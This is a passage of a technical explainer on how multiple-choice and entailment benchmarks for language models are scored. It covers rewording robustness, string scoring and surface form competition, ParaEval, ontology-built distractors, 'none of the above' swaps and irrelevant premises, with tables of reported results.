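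The new wording may also be harder for people to judge. A rare word or an awkward clause can make a careful person hesitate, and some pairs have no clear answer in any wording. Zgreabăn and colleagues found a few dozen SNLI and MNLI pairs on which all the trained models failed, and human annotators had disagreed about 66% of them. In one pair, the premise describes two people signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is that they are signing "their latest novel". Three of five annotators called it entailed. A fair standard for a model would be how often people change their own answers when someone rewords the same pair.

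Giving the same answer after a rewording is not in itself evidence of understanding, because a model that gives every problem the same label has a consistency of 1.0. In the 34-model study, four of the weakest models have the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, almost certainly because they always chose the same option number. This helps explain why consistency and accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters, but +0.79 among larger ones. Srikanth and colleagues found that after 5% or less of the training examples, RoBERTa gave every problem the same answer, so it was highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. Its consistency fell as it learned the task.

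Srikanth and colleagues also tested the link to cues directly by training a model on the extra sentence alone, without the text it bears on. Where that model guessed the label correctly, the sentence's wording probably contained a cue. If RoBERTa depended on such cues and rewording removed them, its answers should change more often on those problems than on the rest. The table compares the two groups on accuracy and consistency, adjusted for how the researchers sampled the problems, and also gives the wording share. The three datasets contain image captions, everyday events and social norms.

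| Problem set | Cue likely: accuracy / consistency / wording share | Cue unlikely: accuracy / consistency / wording share |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 85.8% / 0.914 / 35% | 79.6% / 0.840 / 49% |
| Events | 78.0% / 0.874 / 37% | 79.2% / 0.865 / 41% |
| Norms | 85.8% / 0.909 / 37% | 90.7% / 0.935 / 39% |

In all three sets, wording mattered more where a cue was unlikely, though the difference was sometimes slight. Lost cues therefore cannot be the main reason RoBERTa changed its answers on these problems. However, the test covers only cues within a single sentence and does not measure overlap between premise and hypothesis. To detect the overlap heuristic, an experiment would have to reduce overlap in both entailed and non-entailed pairs and record the direction of each change.

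## Rewording answers when the score is the probability of a string

In most of the rewording studies above, a model generates an answer and the researchers check it. In many multiple-choice tests, researchers instead calculate the probability the model assigns to the exact text of each option and treat the most probable option as the model's choice. Rewording an option then changes the string they score.

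### Naming an option and scoring a string

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) distinguishes label scoring from string scoring. In label scoring, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model picks a letter. In string scoring, the model sees the question without the list, and the researchers add up the log probabilities of each option's tokens:

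log P(option | question) = log P(first token | question) + log P(second token | question and first token) + …

String scoring suits models that have only learned to predict text and may not follow a lettered format. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared string scoring with lettered answers by how steadily scores rose during training, how far they were from chance and how stably they ranked models. For models with 2 billion parameters, string scoring did better in 76% of the comparisons and lettered answers in 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%.

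Scoring answer strings instead of answer letters can change which model looks best. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable setups, one with strings and one with letters, and the rankings largely reversed. The setups also differed in how they averaged and adjusted the scores, so the format is only part of the cause.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses string scoring for models with public weights but has to use written answers for closed models, whose probabilities are not accessible. Comparisons between the two groups therefore mix differences in scoring method with differences between models.

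### How synonyms split the probability

A model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many that are not among the answer options. Holtzman, West and colleagues illustrate this in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

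| String | On the list? | Probability after the question | Probability after a generic prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | no | 0.50 | | |
| a bath | no | 0.20 | | |
| whirlpool bath | yes | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 400 |
| puddle | yes | 0.06 | 0.001 | 60 |
| everything else | no | 0.20 | | |

The model gives 0.74 to some kind of bath and 0.06 to a puddle, but string scoring compares 0.04 with 0.06 and records "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition. Their correction divides out how common the string is in that kind of context:

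corrected score = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | generic prompt)

For this set of commonsense questions the generic prompt was "? the answer is:". In the example, the correction picks the whirlpool bath.

The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the commonsense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of elementary science questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC school science questions.

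Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition. They reversed a test of causes and effects so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which leaves no synonyms to compete. If competition had been hurting plain string scoring, that method should have done better on the reversed test. It did better at four of eight model sizes, tied at one and did worse at three, including the largest. This result only weakly supports their conclusion that competition was the main problem, though the reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden a gain.

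Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out that competition can change the answer only if the probability left for all other strings is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45.

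Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that correcting for this competition generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models. The correction remains useful mainly for models that are trained only to predict text and are not shown the options.

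### ParaEval: several phrasings for every option

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, take a more direct approach, which they call ParaEval. Instead of adjusting the score of one string, they score several phrasings of each option:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 answers the question in its own words. If the answer is correct, it becomes an extra phrasing of the right option.
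2. Claude rewrites every option in several ways, from a bare noun phrase to a long, explicit version.
3. A program removes duplicates and any phrasing that also appears under another option. Each option keeps up to six phrasings, including the original.
4. Each option gets the log probability of its most probable phrasing, and the option with the highest score wins.

The correct answer to one question about ecological relationships is "parasite-host". A 1-billion-parameter model got the question wrong because it gave that string a log probability of −4.2, lower than the −3.6 it gave "mutualism". Rewording the correct answer as "parasitism" raised its log probability to −0.5, and the model then got the question right.

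Rewording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one question, the correct option "They slow down" scored higher than "They speed up" (−9.9 against −12.5), but after rewording, "Their speed increases" scored higher than "Their speed decreases" (−8.1 against −8.2). On ARC-Easy, rewording corrected 102 of the English model's wrong answers but made 149 of its right answers wrong.

To test the method on models that had learned the same things from different wording, Janeiro and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on English web text, and matching models on a Spanish machine translation of it. Each language had its own tokeniser, with about five characters per token in both. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back, so that only the wording differed.

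The table shows how far the English model led the Spanish one, in percentage points. The last two rows compare the two English models.

| Test | Standard scoring: 1B / 3B / 8B | ParaEval: 1B / 3B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation) | 0.8 / 1.3 / 1.6 | −0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.3 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 / 1.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.5 |
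| MMLU | 2.7 / 3.8 / 3.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.4 |
| ARC-Easy, original and back-translated English | 2.3 (1B only) | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag, original and back-translated English | 4.4 (1B only) | −1.3 |

The gaps shrink almost everywhere, which is good evidence that the original wording suited one model better than the other. The English-only comparison is cleaner because the Spanish tests were translations, and their options were often wordier and less idiomatic.

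Several details limit the result. The 1.1-point gap on ARC-Challenge is no larger than the variation between training runs. On ARC-Easy, a Spanish prompt and five solved examples cut the gap from 5.3 points to 1.8 before any rewording. When the researchers divided each score by the option's length, a common adjustment, ParaEval still left a gap of 2.5 points.

The models may also differ in what they know. When they wrote their own answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the English models still led by 2.2 to 6.6 points after the researchers added more accepted answers. When other language models judged the answers, the gaps fell below 2 points, so incomplete answer lists explain part of the difference.

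Scoring each option by its most probable phrasing also affects the results. Averaging over phrasings gave gaps of 4 to 6 points on ARC, because one awkward paraphrase lowers an option's average. Summing the probabilities, which is closer to the correction that surface form competition requires, gave gaps of 0.6 to 1.4 points.

### Rewording only one side

Janeiro and colleagues also added the extra phrasings to only the right answer, or to only the wrong options. The table shows the change from the original accuracy, in percentage points, for the English models with Claude's paraphrases.

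| Test and model size | Original accuracy | Right answer only | Wrong options only | All options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3% | +7.6 | about −12 | −1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9% | +14.4 | about −13 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 54.4% | +13.8 | about −13 | +2.3 |
| HellaSwag, 1B / 3B / 8B | 44.5 / 49.4 / 54.6% | +5.7 / +5.9 / +5.9 | −6 to −10 | −3.0 each |
| MMLU, 1B / 3B / 8B | 33.3 / 37.3 / 41.2% | +29.2 / +28.8 / +28.4 | not reported | +0.7 / +1.0 / +0.9 |

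The method fixes in advance the signs of the effects in the two one-sided columns. The original wording is always among the phrasings, so adding others cannot lower an option's best score. Accuracy therefore cannot fall when only the right answer gets extra phrasings, and it cannot rise when only the wrong options get them. A model with no understanding would show the same two signs, so only the size of the effects is evidence about understanding.

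The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because an option with more phrasings has more chances to get the highest score. With four options in their original wording, a model that scored every phrasing at random would be right 25% of the time. If the right answer had six phrasings and each wrong option had one, six of the nine scores would belong to the right answer, and accuracy would rise to 67%. The effect is smaller in practice because real phrasings of one option tend to score alike. Even so, extra chances could account for most of the 1-billion-parameter model's rise on MMLU from 33.3% to 62.5%.

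Janeiro and colleagues take the one-sided results to mean that many errors are phrasing mismatches, in which the benchmark's wording hides what the model knows. The last column is much weaker evidence for this, because accuracy changes by between −3.0 and +2.3 points once the wrong options also get their best phrasing. The rewording recovers some hidden knowledge and removes a roughly equal number of lucky successes.

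The gains also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. For the smallest model on HellaSwag, rewording the right answer added 5.7 points with Claude's paraphrases, 14.5 with GPT's and 3.5 with Gemini's.

### Why the reported effects differ in size

The gap of "over 2 points" in the abstract, which falls below 1, is the difference between two matched models that answer the same questions. The list of contributions instead gives the change in one model's accuracy when only the right answer gets extra phrasings, an increase of 5 to 8 points.

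The range of 5 to 8 points covers the gains on HellaSwag and for the smallest model on ARC-Easy, but not the gains of about 14 points on ARC-Challenge or 28 to 29 on MMLU. The main text presents the gains of 8, 14 and 14 points as ARC-Easy results at three model sizes, but the two larger models were tested on ARC-Challenge. The jump from 8 to 14 may come from harder questions rather than model size. The gap of −1.3 on HellaSwag between the two English models is an exception to the claim that gaps fall below 1 point.

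### Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters

Janeiro and colleagues repeated the test on four public models. Each cell below gives the change in English accuracy, in percentage points, first when only the right answer gets extra phrasings and then when all options do.

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +3.4 / −0.8 | +6.2 / +0.3 | +4.5 / −3.1 | +12.9 / +1.0 |
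| Qwen2.5-72B | +3.7 / −0.3 | +6.0 / +0.4 | +3.4 / −2.8 | +11.5 / +0.8 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | +3.7 / +0.1 | +7.0 / +0.6 | +3.4 / −3.3 | +8.5 / +1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +5.7 / −0.4 | +9.0 / +0.5 | not reported | +12.8 / +1.4 |

The pattern is the same as in the small models, although most of the one-sided gains are smaller. Janeiro and colleagues describe these gains as an upper bound that makes scores look too good.

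ParaEval reduced the English lead over Spanish in all 15 comparisons, but by only 0.4 to 3.2 points. The lead ranged from 1.7 to 12.2 points under standard scoring and from 0.3 to 9.9 under ParaEval. These models were not trained on matched texts, so much of the remaining lead may be a real difference in ability.

### Comparison with models that name their choice

The ionic-liquids experiment also rewords right and wrong options separately, but almost everything else differs.

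| | ParaEval | Ionic liquids |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | the question, without the options | the claim and the whole list |
| What counts as its choice | the most probable string | every entry it marks True |
| What rewording does | adds phrasings and keeps the best | replaces the option with one paraphrase |
| Direction of a one-sided effect | fixed in advance | free to go either way |
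| Score | accuracy, with one right answer | F1, usually with one to five right answers |

Llama's losses and Gemma's gains from rewording in Sarkar and Saha's test are therefore empirical findings, whereas the direction of the effects in ParaEval is guaranteed. Averaging the two sets of effects would obscure this difference. The ionic-liquids effects are also changes in F1, which are not equivalent to changes in accuracy of the same size.

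In a third experiment, models named their choice and answered each wording separately. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, tested four models that answer questions about sound recordings. They made six reworded versions of the right answers and six of the wrong options, and averaged accuracy over these and the original. This average could have been higher or lower than accuracy on the original wording.

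Rewording the right answers raised average accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen2.5-Omni on the MMAU test, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. Rewording the wrong options lowered accuracy in all 12. Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on MMAU, for instance, fell from 62.7% to 42.7%.

López and colleagues suspect that the models prefer long options, because rewording lengthened the options from an average of 4.3 words to 6.1. Three of the models picked the longest option 50% to 52% of the time, although it was right only 45% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni picked it 42.5% of the time, which fits its smaller reactions to rewording.

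String scoring tends to put longer options at a disadvantage, since each extra token lowers an option's total. A longer paraphrase could therefore help an option when a model names its choice but hurt it when researchers score the string. This is another reason not to pool results from the two methods.

In both ParaEval and the ionic-liquids experiment, the wording of the options affects the score, so a result from one wording partly reflects how well that wording suits the model. Neither experiment identifies the cue responsible. ParaEval's effects concern how familiar a phrase is to a model and would arise even if no option shared a word with the question, so they do not support Sarkar and Saha's suggestion that Gemma favours options that resemble the claim.

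Researchers could use ParaEval's data to test whether sharing more words with the question raises an option's score. Each option has up to six phrasings with nearly the same meaning, each scored separately, so they could compare phrasings of equal length that share more or fewer words with the question.

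## Wrong options built to resemble the right one

ParaEval rewords options that researchers already know to be right or wrong. Building a look-alike wrong option is harder, because a small change to a true statement can leave it true. The quality of such a test therefore depends on how well its wrong options have been checked.

### Three ways to make a look-alike

An expert can write wrong options by editing true statements, as Sarkar and Saha's chemist did by adding false qualifiers. The result depends on the expert's knowledge, and the work is slow. FOLIO, a set of hand-written logic problems in English, took about 980 hours of expert work for 1,435 examples, or about 40 minutes each.

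In adversarial filtering, a language model writes many candidate wrong options, a classifier learns to tell them from right ones, and researchers keep the candidates that the classifier fails to catch. HellaSwag's wrong endings come from this method. Because the filter favours candidates that are hard to tell from a right answer, it also tends to keep any that happen to be true, so people still have to check what remains.

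In formal perturbation, researchers start with a statement in a logical language and change one part of it. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then determines how the changed statement relates to the original. *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes in a field and the relations between them. One covers pizzas and is a common teaching example, and the other two cover materials science and human diseases.

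### The grain-boundary question, step by step

A metal consists of many small crystals, and a grain boundary is the surface where two differently oriented crystals meet. The materials ontology has this axiom about it:

GrainBoundary ⊑ =2 memberOf.(Crystal ⊓ ∃hasRelationalQuality.AngleOfMisalignment)

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "some". The right answer is Vaidya and colleagues' reading of the axiom, which is that every grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment.

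A program edits one position in the formula. It can replace a class with a broader, narrower, neighbouring or incompatible one, raise or lower a number by one, replace "exactly" or "at least" with "some", or replace "some" with "exactly one".

**Checking.** For each edited description, the reasoner answers up to four questions:

1. Must every grain boundary fit the new description?
2. Is it impossible for a grain boundary to fit it?
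3. Does everything that fits the original description also fit the new one?
4. Does everything that fits the new description also fit the original?

The answers sort the edits into four kinds of wrong option. The last column gives the equivalent label in ordinary entailment data.

| Category | Answers | Example | Entailment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1 no, 2 yes | exactly three such crystals | contradiction |
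| Not entailed but possible | 1 no, 2 no | exactly two such *alloy* crystals | neutral |
| Weakening | 1 yes, 3 yes, 4 no | some such crystal | entailment |
| Incomparable | 1 yes, 3 no, 4 no | part of a polycrystal (if the ontology also implied this) | entailment |

The program discards edits that mean the same as the original, as well as those that are true and more specific.

**Wording.** A rule-based program turns each formula into rough English, and GPT-4.1 makes it fluent. GPT-4.1 also writes the question, which asks which option "best describes" a grain boundary. The question is not allowed to use any content word from the options.

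The reasoner's guarantee covers the formulas but not the English. On a plain reading, the axiom's "member of" relation makes the boundary a member of the crystals, but the polished sentences reverse this. Since all the options have the same reversal, the right one is still right. GPT-5.4 then scores each question for quality. On 20 materials questions, its scores differed from a human expert's by an average of 1.33 points on a five-point scale.

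**Similarity.** An embedding model converts each option into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For the lists u and v of two options:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The similarity value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Compared with the right answer, the alloy-crystal option scores 0.976, the option with the wrong number 0.909, and the "some" option 0.856. All three went into the final question. The average similarity is 0.92 for pizzas, 0.81 for materials and 0.91 for diseases. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that a model cannot dismiss the wrong options on surface form alone.

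That conclusion goes too far, because each wrong option differs from the right one in only one place, while two wrong options can differ from each other in two. In the grain-boundary question, "exactly two" appears in two of the four options and plain "crystal" in three, so choosing the most common element in each position gives the right answer without any knowledge of metals. Vaidya and colleagues do not report a run in which the models answered from the options alone.

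### Accuracies, and what counts as an error

The models answered with a single letter, without examples. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Pizzas (112 questions) | Materials (2,491) | Diseases (15,216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 62.5 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 54.5 | 53.8 | 65.9 |
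| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 51.8 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 54.1 |

Companies have released stronger models since, so the top row is not the current limit.

The errors in this table are not all errors of entailment. The wrong options divide as follows, in percent:

| Category | Pizzas | Materials | Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 43.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
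| Not entailed but possible | 20.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |
| Weakening | 35.1 | 36.8 | 52.3 |
| Incomparable | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Vaidya and colleagues describe every wrong option as verified incorrect, but for weakenings and incomparable options, the reasoner has verified that the statement is true of the class. For example, a grain boundary that has exactly two such crystals also has some. A model that picks the "some" option has chosen a true but less specific statement, which is a poorer answer to "which best describes" but not a failure of entailment.

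On the disease questions, a model that recognised every false or unsupported option and guessed among the true ones would score between about 40% and 61%, depending on how the weakenings are spread over the questions. This estimate assumes that the shares in the table hold for the options as printed. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Ministral all score in that range. Their scores are consistent with this kind of error but do not establish it, and Vaidya and colleagues do not report which wrong options the models chose.

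The share of weakenings is partly a design choice. When the program selects three wrong options, it takes contradictions first, then weakenings, then options that are possible but not entailed. Swapping the last two categories would leave far fewer true statements among the wrong options.

The prompt also leaves out the ontology. It contains the question, the four options and an instruction to answer as an expert in the field, so the models have no premise to reason from. For a question about grain boundaries, a model has to use what it learned in training about what a grain boundary is, or infer it from the options.

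### A comparison that would isolate similarity

All the wrong options in this benchmark resemble the right one, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the resemblance matters. Comparing them with unrelated wrong options would not isolate its effect either, because unrelated options differ from the right one in both content and wording, and both differences make them easier to reject.

The comparison needs wrong options with the same logical content in two wordings, one close to the right option and one not. It also needs two wordings of the right option, since otherwise the right answer would stand out whenever the others changed:

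| | Wrong options in original wording | Wrong options reworded |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option in original wording** | alike | different |
| **Right option reworded** | different | alike |

If resemblance misleads a model, the model should be more accurate on average in the two "different" cells than in the two "alike" cells. This comparison cancels out any general effect of rewording the right option or the wrong ones. Every wrong option should be a contradiction or a statement that is not entailed, so that none can be defended as correct.

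Sarkar and Saha's conditions have this layout, but Llama paraphrased their options one at a time, so two options that began alike may not have stayed alike. The rewording has to change the shared part of all four options in the same way, and it has to be checked for changes in meaning. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this check for logic problems by having one model translate formulas into English and back, then using a theorem prover to check that the answer has not changed. They inspected 50 of the resulting problems by hand and found no inconsistency.

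### Replacing the right answer with "none"

Another kind of test replaces the right answer with "none of the other options." A model that has seen the question before, or that associates its words with a particular answer, can no longer pick the familiar answer and has to reject every other option to be correct.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 unpublished questions on university-entrance subjects. Sixteen models answered with no examples and no instruction to reason step by step. The table shows percent accuracy on the English versions before and after the change.

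| Model | MMLU | Relative loss on MMLU | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 → 65 | 27% | 92 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 → 60 | 17% | 60 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 → 58 | 31% | 85 → 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 → 40 | 53% | 87 → 53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78 → 30 | 62% | 75 → 41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 → 9 | 86% | 72 → 14 |

The average relative loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely heavily on memory, and they call DeepSeek-R1-70B the most robust because its loss is smallest. But o3-mini is still more accurate than DeepSeek-R1-70B on both sets after the change.

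*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested six models on medical exam questions, using step-by-step reasoning. The researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

| Model | Original | With none option | Loss in points |
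|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The three middle models lost 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 points, but the article's text and table differ on which model had which loss. The two models trained to reason before answering lost the least, as they did in the larger study. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

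### Other reasons for the losses

People score lower when "None of the above" is the right answer, which contradicts Bedi and colleagues' argument that a model that truly reasons should do equally well after the swap because the clinical reasoning is the same. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an experiment in which this format lowered students' average score from 0.614 to 0.418. The format is harder because recognising one good answer is easier than being sure that three others are bad. The average score of the 28 models that Tam and colleagues tested on MMLU fell further, from 0.738 to 0.350, though the models and the students answered different questions.

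Some questions no longer work after the swap. One asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but when that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o remove such questions, but its judgements matched people's on only 72% of a sample. In the medical study, the clinician did not confirm the swap for 32 of the 100 questions, so a large set whose questions have not been checked individually may contain many with a defensible second-best answer.

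Models may also avoid the none option itself. GPT-3.5 scored 9% on MMLU, far below the 25% it would get by guessing, which lack of knowledge cannot explain. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that "none of the others" is usually a wrong answer in the exams that models have read. If so, the model has learned something about how people write tests, which is different from memorising the answers to these questions.

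Their evidence on memorisation is also mixed. They expected larger losses on questions in their original language, which a model is more likely to have seen. But the average loss was slightly larger on the translations. On MMLU, which was written in English, it was 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in English. On the Spanish exam questions, it was 50.2% in English and 49.8% in Spanish.

As a control, Tam and colleagues replaced a wrong option, rather than the right one, with "None of the above". Average accuracy was 0.674, fairly close to the original 0.738, so the phrase does not confuse models much unless it is the right answer. When it was the right answer, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 80% to 32%. Gemma can therefore select a none option fairly often, so its near-zero F1 on the ionic-liquids lists looks more like an effect of that format.

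Training on such questions helped, partly by changing how readily the model chose the none option. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where the none option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. The average of the two rose by about 10 points, which is a better measure of the improvement than the 29-point gain on the first kind alone.

### Questions the model has already solved

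A model that picks a wrong option after the swap may not have known the answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, remove that possibility by counting only questions that the model got right in all three of its original attempts. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, deleted the right option, and told the model to reply ABSTAIN if no option was valid. The prompt also told the model it would score +4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

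| Model | Original accuracy | Chose a wrong option on questions it had solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

These failures are much rarer than the losses in the 2025 studies, but they are harder to excuse. Mathematics should be the easiest subject for this test, because a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is among the options. Tam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell less in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%). On 340 mixed-subject questions, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of those it had solved.

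Much of the failure comes from assuming that one option must be right. When the prompt stated the penalty but did not mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2%.

The size of the penalty hardly affected how often Gemini chose a wrong option. The rates were 10.2%, 9.1% and 9.9% at penalties of −0.5, −1 and −2. A model that took the penalty into account would abstain more often as the penalty grew. Under the +4 and −1 scoring, choosing an option that has probability p of being right gives an average score of 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/5. A penalty of −2 raises that threshold to 1/3, and a penalty of −0.5 lowers it to 1/9.

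### How the wording and the other options affect rejection

The wording of the none option affects how often models choose it. GPT-4o-mini chose it correctly 37.6% of the time when it read "Answer not found" and 47.6% when it read "None of the above". Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found a larger difference on difficult clinical cases from a medical journal. When the options were three wrong diagnoses and one alternative, GPT-5.2 chose the alternative in about 50% of cases if it read "None of the above", 25% if it read "I don't know" and 20% if it read "I need assistance".

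Guo and colleagues call the gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones a "humility deficit". The label doesn't fit the lower figures well, because the three phrases mean different things. A model that has ruled out every diagnosis on the list has a reason to choose "None of the above" but not "I don't know".

Their results are relevant to resemblance because each additional plausible diagnosis made GPT-5.2 less likely to reject the list, and this effect was three to four times as strong as the loss of accuracy when the right diagnosis was present. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. These models could reliably choose the none option only when the wrong answers were easy to rule out, and failed when they had to make fine distinctions. But neither study varied likeness while holding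 difficulty constant.

A model can fail a test whose correct answer is "none" without relying on surface cues, and passing doesn't prove that it reasoned. A program that counts shared words would pass if it chose "none" whenever no other option shared enough words with the question. Asking for every wrong option instead would avoid the word "none". *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes both versions, one with a "none" option and one that asks the model to select the three incorrect options. Comparing a model's results on the same questions in both versions could show whether it has trouble rejecting wrong answers or only avoids saying "none".

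### Irrelevant premises

Researchers use "distractor" for wrong answer options and also for irrelevant premises, which are extra statements in the given text that do not affect the answer. For example, the premises "Every nurse on night duty gets extra pay" and "Ada is a nurse on night duty" entail the hypothesis "Ada gets extra pay". Adding the irrelevant premise "Every nurse on night duty wears a badge" does not change this. A look-alike wrong option would be a false hypothesis, such as "Ada gets no extra pay".

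An irrelevant premise should leave the model's answer unchanged, while a look-alike option tests whether the answer changes when a small difference in wording alters the meaning.

Zheng and colleagues built 2,880 logic problems in which a model has to call a conclusion true, false or unknown. They added up to 20 irrelevant rules that share terms with the relevant ones. The table shows percent accuracy on 576 problems at each level.

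| Model | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 96.4 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 89.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.9 | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 54.7 | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 66.2 | −21.5 |
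| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.4 | −26.4 |

The added length does not explain the losses. Twenty rules lengthen a problem by about 600 tokens, and when Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler instead, Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, almost the same as without the filler. The rules probably do more harm than filler because they share terms with the relevant rules, so a model has to work out where they lead before it can skip them. But the filler test does not isolate the effect of shared terms, because rules about unrelated things would also look like part of the problem and take effort to rule out.

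Reasoning before answering nearly removed the effect in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. These results do not show whether the same models would reject look-alike options, because the conclusions they judged were not built to resemble one another.

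## Tests that hide the premise or change what it is about

Zheng and colleagues made their logic problems harder by adding irrelevant rules to the premises. Other researchers use partial-input tests, in which a model gets only part of each problem, such as the hypothesis without its premise or the answer options without the question. If the answer depends on the missing part, the model should score no better than chance. A score above chance means that the remaining part contains a cue to the answer.

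Other tests keep the premise but change what it is about, for instance by swapping the names in it. These can expose a model that interprets every sentence correctly but answers from what it learned in training.

### Hypotheses without premises

For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

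| | SNLI | MNLI, same genres as in training | MNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

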